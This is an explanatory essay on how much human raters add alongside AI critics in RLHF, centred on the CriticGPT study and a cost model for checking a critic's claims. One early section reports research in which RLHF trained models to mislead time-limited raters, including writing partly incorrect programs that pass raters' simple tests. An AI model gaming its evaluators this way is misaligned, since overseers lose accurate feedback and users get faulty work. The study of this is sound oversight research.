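# How much a human rater adds as AI critics grow stronger

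## Raters, critics and the two comparisons that matter

Companies that develop large language models pay people to judge the models' answers, and use those judgements to train the models further. The judging gets harder as the answers get longer and more technical. One remedy is the AI critic, a model that is given a question and another model's answer and writes a critique of what is wrong with the answer. A human rater reads the critique before giving a rating. In 2022, AI critics wrote worse critiques than people did. By 2024, a critic could find more planted bugs in code than experienced contractors could, which raises the question of how much a human rater still adds.

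The answer depends heavily on what one compares the human-and-critic team with, and it is easy to pick a comparison that flatters the team.

### How a rating becomes a training target

The training method in question is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing sample answers for the model to imitate. From there the method runs in a loop:

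1. The policy, meaning the model in training, produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Human raters mark which answers they prefer.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and can then score any answer.
4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process. The reward model saves money, because asking a person about every answer the policy produces in training would be too expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare two answers because people score single answers inconsistently.

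The link between scores and preferences is a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its standard form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that the rater prefers y₁ is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if y₁ scores two points higher. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices raters made.

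The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. If raters regularly prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the next step trains the policy to sound confident. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but consistent ones don't, which is why the policy can exploit them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a rater short of time approves it, and how the training reward scores it. They trained two small models, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. With a reward model built from ordinary chat preferences, approval of the reading answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness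 barely changed in either case. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

The programming half shows the mechanism most clearly. The raters tended to check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests. The policy learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the raters' tests. The study is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a current system, because the reward was a stand-in for human ratings, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had limited time.

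### What a critic does, and how to score it

The argument for critics was that if rater mistakes end up in the policy, fewer mistakes should mean a better policy. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, reasoned that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. With a critic, the rater spends part of the job checking reported bugs instead of searching for them.

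The researchers asked people to list the flaws in short summaries, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques to draw on. People with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. To check whether they had simply accepted false complaints, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. Assisted readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unassisted readers, and the writers judged about the same share of complaints valid in both groups (71% and 73%). The model's critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, though they were substantially less helpful than critiques written by people.

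Scoring a critique takes two numbers. Suppose an answer has four real faults and a critique makes five claims about it. Three correctly describe different faults, and the other two describe faults that the answer does not have.

- Recall is the share of the real faults that the critique mentions: 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true and worth making: 3 out of 5, or 60%.

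The two false claims are hallucinated problems, but a true but trivial complaint would also count against precision. If a human rater then edits the critique and strikes out both false claims, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 75%. Recall rises only if the rater spots the fourth fault, which the critic missed, and it falls to 50% if the rater strikes out a true claim by mistake. Deleting false claims and finding missed faults are separate skills, so a rater who is good at deleting may still find no new faults.

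Computing recall requires knowing how many faults there are, which is the reason for the planted flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) planted bugs too. They also asked contractors whether a critique left out any clear and severe problem, a quality they call comprehensiveness and liken to recall.

A critic leaves the rating to a person and changes what that person sees beforehand, whereas an AI rater gives the verdict or score itself. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for instance, the researchers trained reward models on an AI's preference labels instead of human ones, so the AI took over the rater's job. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguish AI that assists a rater from AI that rates in isolation, and hope to combine people and AI into a signal stronger than either gives alone.

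The same model can both judge and critique answers, though not equally well. Saunders and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer had flaws and, as a separate task, to write a critique. They found no clear sign that critique-writing caught up with judging as the models grew. A model may detect that an answer is bad but still fail to show a human why.

### Better than whom?

Suppose raters working alone judge 60% of answers correctly, the AI alone judges 85% correctly, and raters with the AI's help judge 78% correctly. These scores are made up, but the pattern is common. The AI's help makes the raters 18 points more accurate, but they are still 7 points less accurate than the AI alone.

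*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names the two comparisons. Augmentation means the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, means the human with AI does better than either alone. The made-up team has augmentation without complementarity.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is good. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can achieve it by always following the advice of a more accurate AI, in which case it is unclear why the person is involved. In the made-up case, a rater who added nothing and simply copied the AI would score 85%, a gain of 25 points.

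The quantity that isolates the person's contribution is the marginal value of the human:

V = Q(human with AI) − Q(AI alone)

Q is the chosen measure of quality. The made-up scores give V = 78 − 85 = −7, and the rater who copies gets V = 0. The table also shows two real tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The AI's accuracy and the interface that showed people its predictions were the same in both tasks.

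| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Gain over human alone | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up scores | 60% | 85% | 78% | +18 | −7 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

The hotel-review team had the larger gain over unaided people, but it was also the only one of the two teams with a negative V. Ranking the teams by their gains alone would put them in the wrong order.

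Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split when they pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human–AI teams did better than humans working alone (0.64 on a standardised scale where 0.5 is a medium effect) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (−0.23). The second average may understate how well teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and reports that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies with such feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, though the paper's authors call this result tentative.

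A positive V means the team beats the AI alone, while complementarity means it beats both the AI and the person alone. These are equivalent when the AI is the better judge, but when the person is better, a team can beat the AI and still do worse than the person alone. The difference rarely matters for strong critics.

The choice of Q matters more. Accuracy is enough for a verdict, but Q for a critique could be recall or precision, and V can differ between the two. When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, the critic they built for code, human-critic teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so V was near zero for recall and positive for precision.

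Developers ultimately care about the quality of the policy that training produces, which neither comparison measures. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critic assistance, but that they could not afford to run it. They assume that catching more bugs gives better training data and a better policy, but note that this could fail if a critic removes some human biases and introduces consistent new ones. V also leaves out cost. The contractors in that study took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique, so a human rater may not be worth the cost even when V is positive.

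Augmentation is still the right test in some settings. Vaccaro and colleagues mention those where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, so a person will decide regardless and the only question is how well. A developer choosing how to produce millions of training labels can usually use the AI alone, so V is the relevant number.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Supervising the policy is not nearly solved once the critic is better than humans, because the gap between the critic and humans is only one of the two that matter.

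The critic–rater gap is the difference between the critic's and the human rater's skill at finding faults. It directly affects V, because the better the critic is relative to the rater, the less room the rater has to improve on it. The critic–policy gap is the difference in capability between the critic and the policy, the model whose answers it criticises. It affects how many of the policy's faults the critic misses.

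Human raters' ability stays roughly constant, while the policy improves with each new model. If a developer uses an older or cheaper critic to evaluate its newest policy, the critic could easily outperform every human rater and still be far behind the policy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap between overseer and system widens.

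Saunders and colleagues found that stronger models' answers are harder to criticise. Raters found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with over 30% of the strongest models', partly because those answers were better. But even among answers in which raters had found a flaw, a given critic was less able to criticise the stronger models' answers helpfully. In the summarisation task, larger models improved at criticising faster than their answers became harder to criticise. The researchers saw no strong reason to treat this as a general rule, though, and the results on their synthetic tasks were less clear.

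The critic–rater gap can also change without a change in the critic–policy gap. In the 2022 experiment, the critic and the policy were the same model, so there was no gap in general capability between them, and people wrote better critiques than the model did. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint (the same saved state of a partly trained model), and the critic found more planted bugs than the contractors did. The critic–rater gap also depends on which raters are compared with the critic. McAleese and colleagues caution that their contractors were representative of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, not the best reviewers one could hire.

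A human rater who finds fewer faults than an AI critic may still be useful, because they may find different ones. How much they add depends on how often they are right where the AI is wrong.

### Verdicts are not critiques

Much of the best-measured evidence on human-AI teams comes from AI systems that do the task directly instead of critiquing another model's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking model that rates whether a sentence is accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual human raters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini answer the test questions. On the questions where it was least confident, unaided people scored 28.4%, people who saw its two likeliest answers with explanations scored 38.3%, and the model alone scored 37.7%.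 The aided people therefore beat unaided people by almost ten points (augmentation) and the model alone by about half a point (V), which is too little to mean much on a subset of 191 questions. The largest of these studies, by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans, and its AI also gave answers, not critiques.

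These studies are useful because critic experiments of that size are scarce, but applying their results to critics could underestimate or overestimate how much a human adds. People might add more beside a critic than beside an AI rater, because they can check a critique claim by claim but can mostly only trust or distrust a bare verdict. They might also add less, because critiques are one-sided and could make raters too harsh. Saunders and colleagues had their model criticize even perfect answers, and raters who saw critiques of model-written summaries gave the summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, against 5.6 from raters who did not. Some of that drop reflects real flaws that the critiques exposed, but some could be undue harshness, which a balanced AI rater would not encourage.

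The type of task may matter too. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone when the task was to choose among fixed options. For tasks that involved producing open-ended content, the estimate was positive, but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not distinguishable from zero. Rating an answer is a choosing task, while editing a critique seems closer to producing content. Findings about AI raters are most likely to carry over to AI critics when participants saw the model's reasoning as well as its verdict, as in some of Jain and colleagues' conditions, and least likely when they saw only a label.

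## The CriticGPT experiment: fewer false criticisms, no more real ones

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues published what they called the first demonstration that a method like this helps people find more problems in a chatbot's real training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4, and the raters were contractors reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written. The models are long out of date, but Shi and colleagues still cited the study as their example of an AI critic in October 2026. The study scored critiques from the contractors alone, from CriticGPT alone and from the two together, so we can compare the scores to see what the human added.

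### Code with known bugs

McAleese and colleagues needed known bugs to score critiques against, so they built two test sets from the answers in OpenAI's training data in which at least half the lines were Python.

In one set, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and then described each one as if a colleague had caught it in code review. In the paper's example, a function should create several separate empty lists, but the edited version creates several references to the same list, so a change to one changes them all. The contractors could use a critic as they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

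The other set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. These were answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These bugs were more natural than the planted ones, but less severe and easier for people to spot.

The planted bugs are skewed toward harder ones, since a critic sometimes misses them, while the natural bugs are skewed toward easier ones, since a person has already found them. Neither set targets the bugs that ChatGPT makes on its own and that people overlook, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

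Every test item also contained a bug, so the experiment did not measure how well contractors reject false criticisms of correct answers. In ordinary rating work, many answers have no serious fault, and a false criticism can turn a good rating into a bad one. The experiment may therefore understate the value of deleting false criticisms.

### How the contractor and the critic worked together

The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken. They spent a median of around fifty minutes on each critique.

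To create a human-critic team, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique. The contractor could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones.

One of the paper's sample critiques shows what a contractor would edit. The task is to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". A file in a folder called /safedir2 would also pass this check, so CriticGPT was right to call it insecure. CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never mentions writing, and that printing error messages might expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues comment that the critic found a real vulnerability but overstated the other issues. A contractor who kept the first comment and deleted the others would improve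 this critique without finding any problems in the code themselves.

### How the researchers scored a critique

Other contractors from the same pool compared four critiques of the same code side by side. They could see the description of the known bug but did not know whether a person, a model or a team had written each critique, and nobody graded their own work.

They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

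- Does it include the known bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (This is comprehensiveness.)
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem? (The paper calls these hallucinated bugs.)
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The researchers mostly used these scores to work out win rates. For example, a critique that scores 2 for comprehensiveness beats one that scores 1, and a tie counts as half a win. They did this because people are more consistent when comparing critiques on one screen than when using a 7-point scale across many screens.

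The questions about nitpicks and fake problems only roughly measure precision, because they cover whether a critique contains at least one bad claim, not what share of its claims are bad. A contractor who deletes three of the critic's four false claims greatly raises the critique's precision, but the critique may get little credit for this because one fake problem remains. Long critiques are also at a disadvantage, since each extra comment is another chance for an error.

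### The trade-off that the team had to beat

The critic can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims. McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include a spurious claim. So if a human working with the critic makes fewer false claims than the critic alone, that isn't enough to show that the human adds value. A developer might get the same reduction more cheaply by asking the critic for shorter critiques.

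The researchers could test this because they had built a control for the length of a critique, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, called highlights, each followed by a comment on what is wrong there. The search builds them up as follows:

1. Force the critic to begin a highlight, and sample four different continuations.
2. Score the four with a reward model, which the researchers had trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique, and keep the best two.
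3. Force each of these to begin another highlight, sample four continuations of each, and again keep the best two.
4. Stop after four rounds in total, then choose the best critique from all the rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three rounds produces 8, so there are 28 to choose from. The winner is the one with the highest value of

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

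Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of highlights. `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a number that the researchers set, and it determines how much reward-model score they will give up for one more highlight. Some made-up scores show how it works:

| Critique | Reward model's score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
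| 2 highlights | 1.5 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 highlights | 1.1 | 1.1 | **2.3** | 4.3 |
| 5 highlights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | **4.4** |

With the modifier at zero, the search picks the short, careful critique. As the modifier rises, it picks longer critiques that the reward model scores lower. The reward model still limits the padding, because the search won't pick a critique with a very poor score, however many highlights it has.

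McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights. The usual setting averaged four. They plotted how comprehensive the critiques were against how well they avoided hallucinations and nitpicks. The points form a Pareto frontier, a curve along which the critic can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other.

The search mattered because training alone reduced CriticGPT's spurious claims compared with ordinary ChatGPT but could also make its critiques less comprehensive on the natural bugs. Adding the same search and reward model to ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision.

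### What the team achieved

Contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than alone, on both the planted and the natural bugs, but these critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Contractors working alone produced far fewer hallucinations and nitpicks than the models. With CriticGPT's help, they produced more than they did alone but fewer than CriticGPT did.

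The researchers also used the natural bugs to compare the team with the critic alone at different length settings. No setting gave the critic as good a combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy as the team's. This is the study's best evidence that the human adds something, because it shows that the contractors did more than shorten the critique. They were better than the critic and its reward model at choosing which comments to drop.

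McAleese and colleagues describe this result in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in the introduction that teams go beyond the frontier "by writing more comprehensive critiques", but in the caption to the bar chart that teams do not increase comprehensiveness. These statements can both be true because the team can be compared with CriticGPT at different settings. The team is about as comprehensive as CriticGPT at its usual setting and makes fewer spurious claims. It is more comprehensive than a CriticGPT adjusted to make equally few spurious claims. A developer who is happy with the usual setting therefore gets fewer spurious claims by adding a human, but doesn't find more bugs.

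### What the contractors did with the critic's comments

The researchers logged how contractors edited the pre-filled critiques. Contractors often left comments unchanged and often deleted them. They reworded comments or added new ones less often.

This fits the results, since a team that mostly deletes comments should perform like the critic with some of its mistakes removed. But the log counts the contractors' actions without recording whether each was right, so it doesn't measure how many good comments they deleted or how many of their additions were real bugs.

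The contractors may have added few criticisms partly because they had little to add. McAleese and colleagues thought unaided contractors caught fewer planted bugs than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and then because of gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance) and the difficulty of some of the bugs. In the training data for planted bugs, the human critiques averaged 126 tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one), against 310 for the models' critiques. Someone who doesn't know a library won't find the bug that the critic missed in it, but may still be able to check a specific complaint by running the code.

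The other possibility, which an independent experiment suggests, is that seeing the critique first discourages people from searching. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit much as OpenAI's contractors did.

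GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. After developers edited them, the median review contained 50%, the same as the median review written from scratch. So developers who could find half of the issues on their own added few to a list that was missing more than half. Few of the comments they added were about planted issues, and they tended to stay on the lines GPT-4 had already marked. Together, the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the reviews written from scratch.

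The developers also deleted much less than one would expect from OpenAI's log, keeping an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported. This matters for the CriticGPT result because a team that deletes little can't be much more precise than its critic. The experiments used different critics, code and instructions, and Tufano and colleagues warn that theirs may have been too small to detect real differences. But people added few real issues in both experiments, and they deleted often only in OpenAI's.

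For the remaining third of the reviews, the developers started from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. The developers kept almost everything, but checking the list still took time. They spent an average of 57 minutes on a review, compared with 42 minutes from scratch, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Did people prefer the team's critiques?

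The overall ratings give a less favourable picture of the team. On the natural bugs, the contractors who did the grading preferred:

| Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over an unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), opens with the claim that people who get help from CriticGPT outperform people without help 60% of the time. "Outperform" means that another contractor preferred the resulting critique. This comparison is in the second row of the table and measures augmentation. The first row shows that CriticGPT alone did at least as well against people without help.

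The 2.4-point difference between the critic and the team is well within the noise, so it doesn't show that adding a human made the critiques worse. A 69% interval extends only about one standard error either side of the estimate. The more usual 95% intervals would run from roughly 58% to 67% for the critic and from 56% to 65% for the team. Both intervals are clearly above 50%, so the critic and the team each beat the unaided contractors.

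The table also has no direct match between the team and the critic. One can estimate the result with the Elo model, a rating system from chess that McAleese and colleagues used to summarise their comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If an unaided contractor has a rating of 0, a win rate of 62.8% gives the critic a rating of about 91, and a win rate of 60.4% gives the team about 73. With an 18-point advantage, the critic would beat the team about 52.5% of the time, which is close to even. This calculation assumes that one rating can predict every match, which is doubtful here because the team's critique is an edited copy of the critic's. People who saw the two together might clearly prefer one, even if both did about equally well in separate matches against a third critique.

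Still, the result is a little surprising. If the team is as comprehensive as the critic and makes fewer false claims, its critiques ought to be better overall, and the researchers had told the graders to favour accuracy and avoid nitpicks. The gain in accuracy may have been too small to affect many overall ratings, or the editing may have made the critiques worse in some other way. The team may also be better, but the study was too noisy to show it. The overall ratings provide no evidence that adding a human improves the critiques, so the only evidence for the human's value comes from the separate measures of hallucinations and nitpicks.

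### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code, unlike the tasks CriticGPT had been trained on. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers marked flawless without seeing a critique, the new rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

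The critic helped to locate bad ratings, but the fourfold difference overstates how much it helped a person judge any particular answer. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down. Unaided raters would then also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers, and reading the critique would have made no difference. The real overlap is unlikely to be that complete, but without knowing the share of answers flagged, one can't separate the benefit of choosing which answers to review from the benefit of reading the critique.

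The contractor thought the critic's complaint justified a much lower rating in only 24% of cases. Some of the other complaints were presumably true but minor. But if OpenAI had automatically marked down every flagged answer, a human reviewer would have rejected most of the changes. On this evidence, the critic was useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but it flagged answers far too readily to decide the ratings.

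Some of that filtering can be automated. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, they caught problems more often and saw fewer hallucinations. They did not compare this automatic filter with the contractors' judgement, so it's unclear how much of the contractors' work it could have replaced.

### Who decides that a criticism is false?

The main weakness of the team result is that people with the same background did the editing and the grading. Suppose the critic correctly reports an obscure bug. A contractor who doesn't know the library involved thinks the complaint is wrong and deletes it. A grader who doesn't know the library either then marks the critic's original version as containing a fake problem. The team gets credit for removing a hallucination when it actually deleted a real finding. Its comprehensiveness score may not drop either,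 since the grader doesn't think anything is missing.

In that case, the study would show fewer false criticisms and no loss of real ones. The known bugs provide some protection, because graders had a description of each one and could see whether a critique included it. They had no such check for the critic's other claims.

This concern seems justified by the researchers' own data. Graders agreed much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained a hallucination or a nitpick, or whether it was comprehensive. The human-AI team's advantage is therefore on one of the measures that graders agreed about least. On low-rated code without a reference bug, graders often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues give this as one reason for planting bugs, noting that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims and to spot important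 issues that a critique leaves out.

Another sample critique shows why. CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and objected that the way it imported a library could cause a clash with an older, insecure one, and that it discarded a tag that could reveal whether a message had been altered. According to the paper's caption, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which. A contractor would have to know a fair amount about Python's encryption libraries to decide what to delete.

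In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, who ran the human-critic experiments for the 2024 paper, discussed a later code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. She said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code that wasn't theirs. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of close study that it was right. A contractor in the 2024 study typically spent less than an hour on an entire critique of someone else's code.

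The result also may not extend to longer programs or more scattered bugs. The answers were short, averaging about 400 tokens in the training set with planted bugs, and the contractors never had to navigate a project with many files. Most of the bugs could be traced to one place, but OpenAI acknowledged that real mistakes can be spread across an answer. A person's deletions could be less reliable in such cases, because checking a claim would require understanding more of the program.

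The experiment also graded the critiques people wrote, while training uses their ratings. A rater might write a good critique and still give a poor rating, and OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing the critic's hallucinations. In several other experiments, McAleese and colleagues scored contractors' verdicts on competition programming problems directly, and had difficulty getting the critics to help people pick the correct solution. The researchers also did not train a policy on the team's labels, so they could not say what balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims would produce the best policy.

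### Critics that do their own deleting

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to build similar models into its process for collecting human ratings. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the 2024 critic was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their own reviewer can read the whole project and run code. They also trained it to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, accepting a modest loss of recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

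In 2024, the human's measurable contribution was deleting bad comments. A critic that filters out more of its own bad comments leaves fewer for a person to delete, though there still seem to be plenty. At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. Outside OpenAI, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. These figures aren't error rates, since a developer can ignore a correct comment or accept a wrong one, but they suggest that sorting good comments from bad still takes real work.

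Trębacz and colleagues use different settings for the automated checks that help train their code-writing models. They try to catch as many potential mistakes as possible and accept that the checks may be over-sensitive. If they are right, precision matters most when a person has to read the critique, and what contractors contributed in 2024 is worth less when the critic's output goes straight into training.

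## When checking a critic's claims stops paying

A rater who deletes a critic's false claims will also delete some true ones by mistake. When the critic is often wrong, the rater removes far more false claims than true ones. As the critic improves, the same rater catches fewer errors and wrongly deletes more true claims, until checking does more harm than good. Under the assumptions below, this happens when about 91% of the critic's claims are true. Human checkers have recently reported rates close to that for some AI systems.

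### The rater as a filter

Imagine that each of the critic's claims passes through the rater, who either keeps it or deletes it. Three numbers describe what happens:

- p is the share of the critic's claims that are true, which is the critic's precision.
- a is the probability that the rater keeps a true claim.
- b is the probability that the rater keeps a false claim.

A perfect rater has a = 1 and b = 0, while a rater who waves everything through has a = b = 1. Out of all the critic's claims, a share pa is true and survives, and a share (1 − p)b is false and survives. If each true claim describes a different fault, then:

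precision after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

recall after filtering = a × the critic's recall

Suppose the critic makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and the rater keeps 95% of the true claims and half of the false ones. On average that leaves 66.5 true claims and 15 false ones, so precision rises from 70% to 82%. If the critic's original claims covered 80% of the answer's faults, the edited critique covers 76%.

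A rater can make a critique more precise without making it better. Precision rises whenever a is greater than b, which only requires the rater to do better than deleting at random. If a critic were already 95% precise, the rater would raise its precision to 97%, but for every 100 claims would delete 4.75 true ones to remove 2.5 false ones.

To decide whether the trade is worth making, let C_F be the cost of leaving a false claim in the critique, C_T the cost of losing a true one, and L the labour cost of checking a claim. Compared with using the critique unedited, the net gain per claim is:

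gain = (1 − p)(1 − b)C_F − p(1 − a)C_T − L

This is the marginal value of the human, counted in costs. With the same rater (a = 0.95, b = 0.5), equal costs of 1 and free labour:

- at p = 0.70, the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.115
- at p = 0.95, the gain is 0.05 × 0.50 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0225

The gain is zero at p = 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91.

If deleting a true claim does as much harm as keeping a false one, and labour is free, filtering is worthwhile when more than half of the deleted claims are false. In the 70% case, 15 of the rater's 18.5 deletions are right. In the 95% case, only 2.5 of 7.25 are right, even though the rater is just as skilled. A developer could test whether filtering is worthwhile by having a stronger expert check a sample of deleted claims. OpenAI's log of contractors' edits to CriticGPT's critiques isn't enough for this test, because it doesn't record which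 deletions were right.

The model leaves out the faults that raters find themselves and the exaggerated claims that they tone down instead of deleting. Doing either would add to the human's value, though CriticGPT's contractors did each less often than they deleted claims.

### Unequal costs

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. With free labour, the break-even point is where

p / (1 − p) = (1 − b)/(1 − a) × C_F/C_T

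For the rater above, (1 − b)/(1 − a) is 10, which gives these results:

| Cost of losing a true claim, relative to leaving in a false one | Filtering pays if the critic's precision is below |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 98% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 91% |
| Double | 83% |
| Five times | 67% |
| Ten times | 50% |

So the same person could be worth employing to check a 90%-precise critic in one job and harmful in another. When developers read the comments themselves, false alarms do a lot of harm, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. OpenAI tolerates false alarms in the automated checks that help train its coding models in order to catch more mistakes, which corresponds to a row near the bottom of the table.

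Counting the rater's labour lowers the break-even point further. If discarding a true claim does as much harm as leaving a false one in, the break-even precision is (0.5 − L)/0.55, where L is the labour of checking one claim relative to that harm. When L is 0.1, checking stops being worthwhile once the critic's precision reaches about 73%, instead of 91% with labour ignored.

Trębacz and colleagues use a similar sum to describe which comments OpenAI's code reviewer should make in the first place:

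P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

A comment is worth making if this is positive. They add that a correct comment about style can still have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook. A critic that applies this rule well will withhold its least certain claims. That raises p and may also raise b, because the false claims that remain are the convincing ones. If b rises to 0.8 while a stays at 0.95, the break-even point with equal costs and free labour falls from 91% to 80%.

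### When true claims are too subtle to confirm

So far the rater's ability to recognise a true claim has stayed fixed. It will probably fall as critics improve, because stronger critics also report subtler faults, and raters may delete claims they can't confirm.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and one case shows how hard it can be to confirm a critic's claim. A paper claimed to prove that a neural network would, under certain conditions, never give two different graphs the same representation. GPT-5 flagged one step of the proof as assuming too much. To confirm that this mattered, the human reviewer constructed two different graphs that had the same representation, which showed that the theorem was false. A reviewer with less mathematical knowledge or less time could easily have dismissed the objection as pedantic.

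Suppose that a drops by 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in p, starting from a = 0.95 at p = 0.70. Keeping b at 0.5, with equal costs and free labour, the gain per claim becomes:

| Critic's precision (p) | True claims kept (a) | Gain | Gain if a had stayed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | +0.115 | +0.115 |
| 80% | 90% | +0.020 | +0.060 |
| 90% | 85% | −0.085 | +0.005 |
| 95% | 82.5% | −0.141 | −0.023 |

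The break-even point is now 82%. The rate of decline is invented, but the direction matters because it means human checking can stop helping well before a critic stops making false claims.

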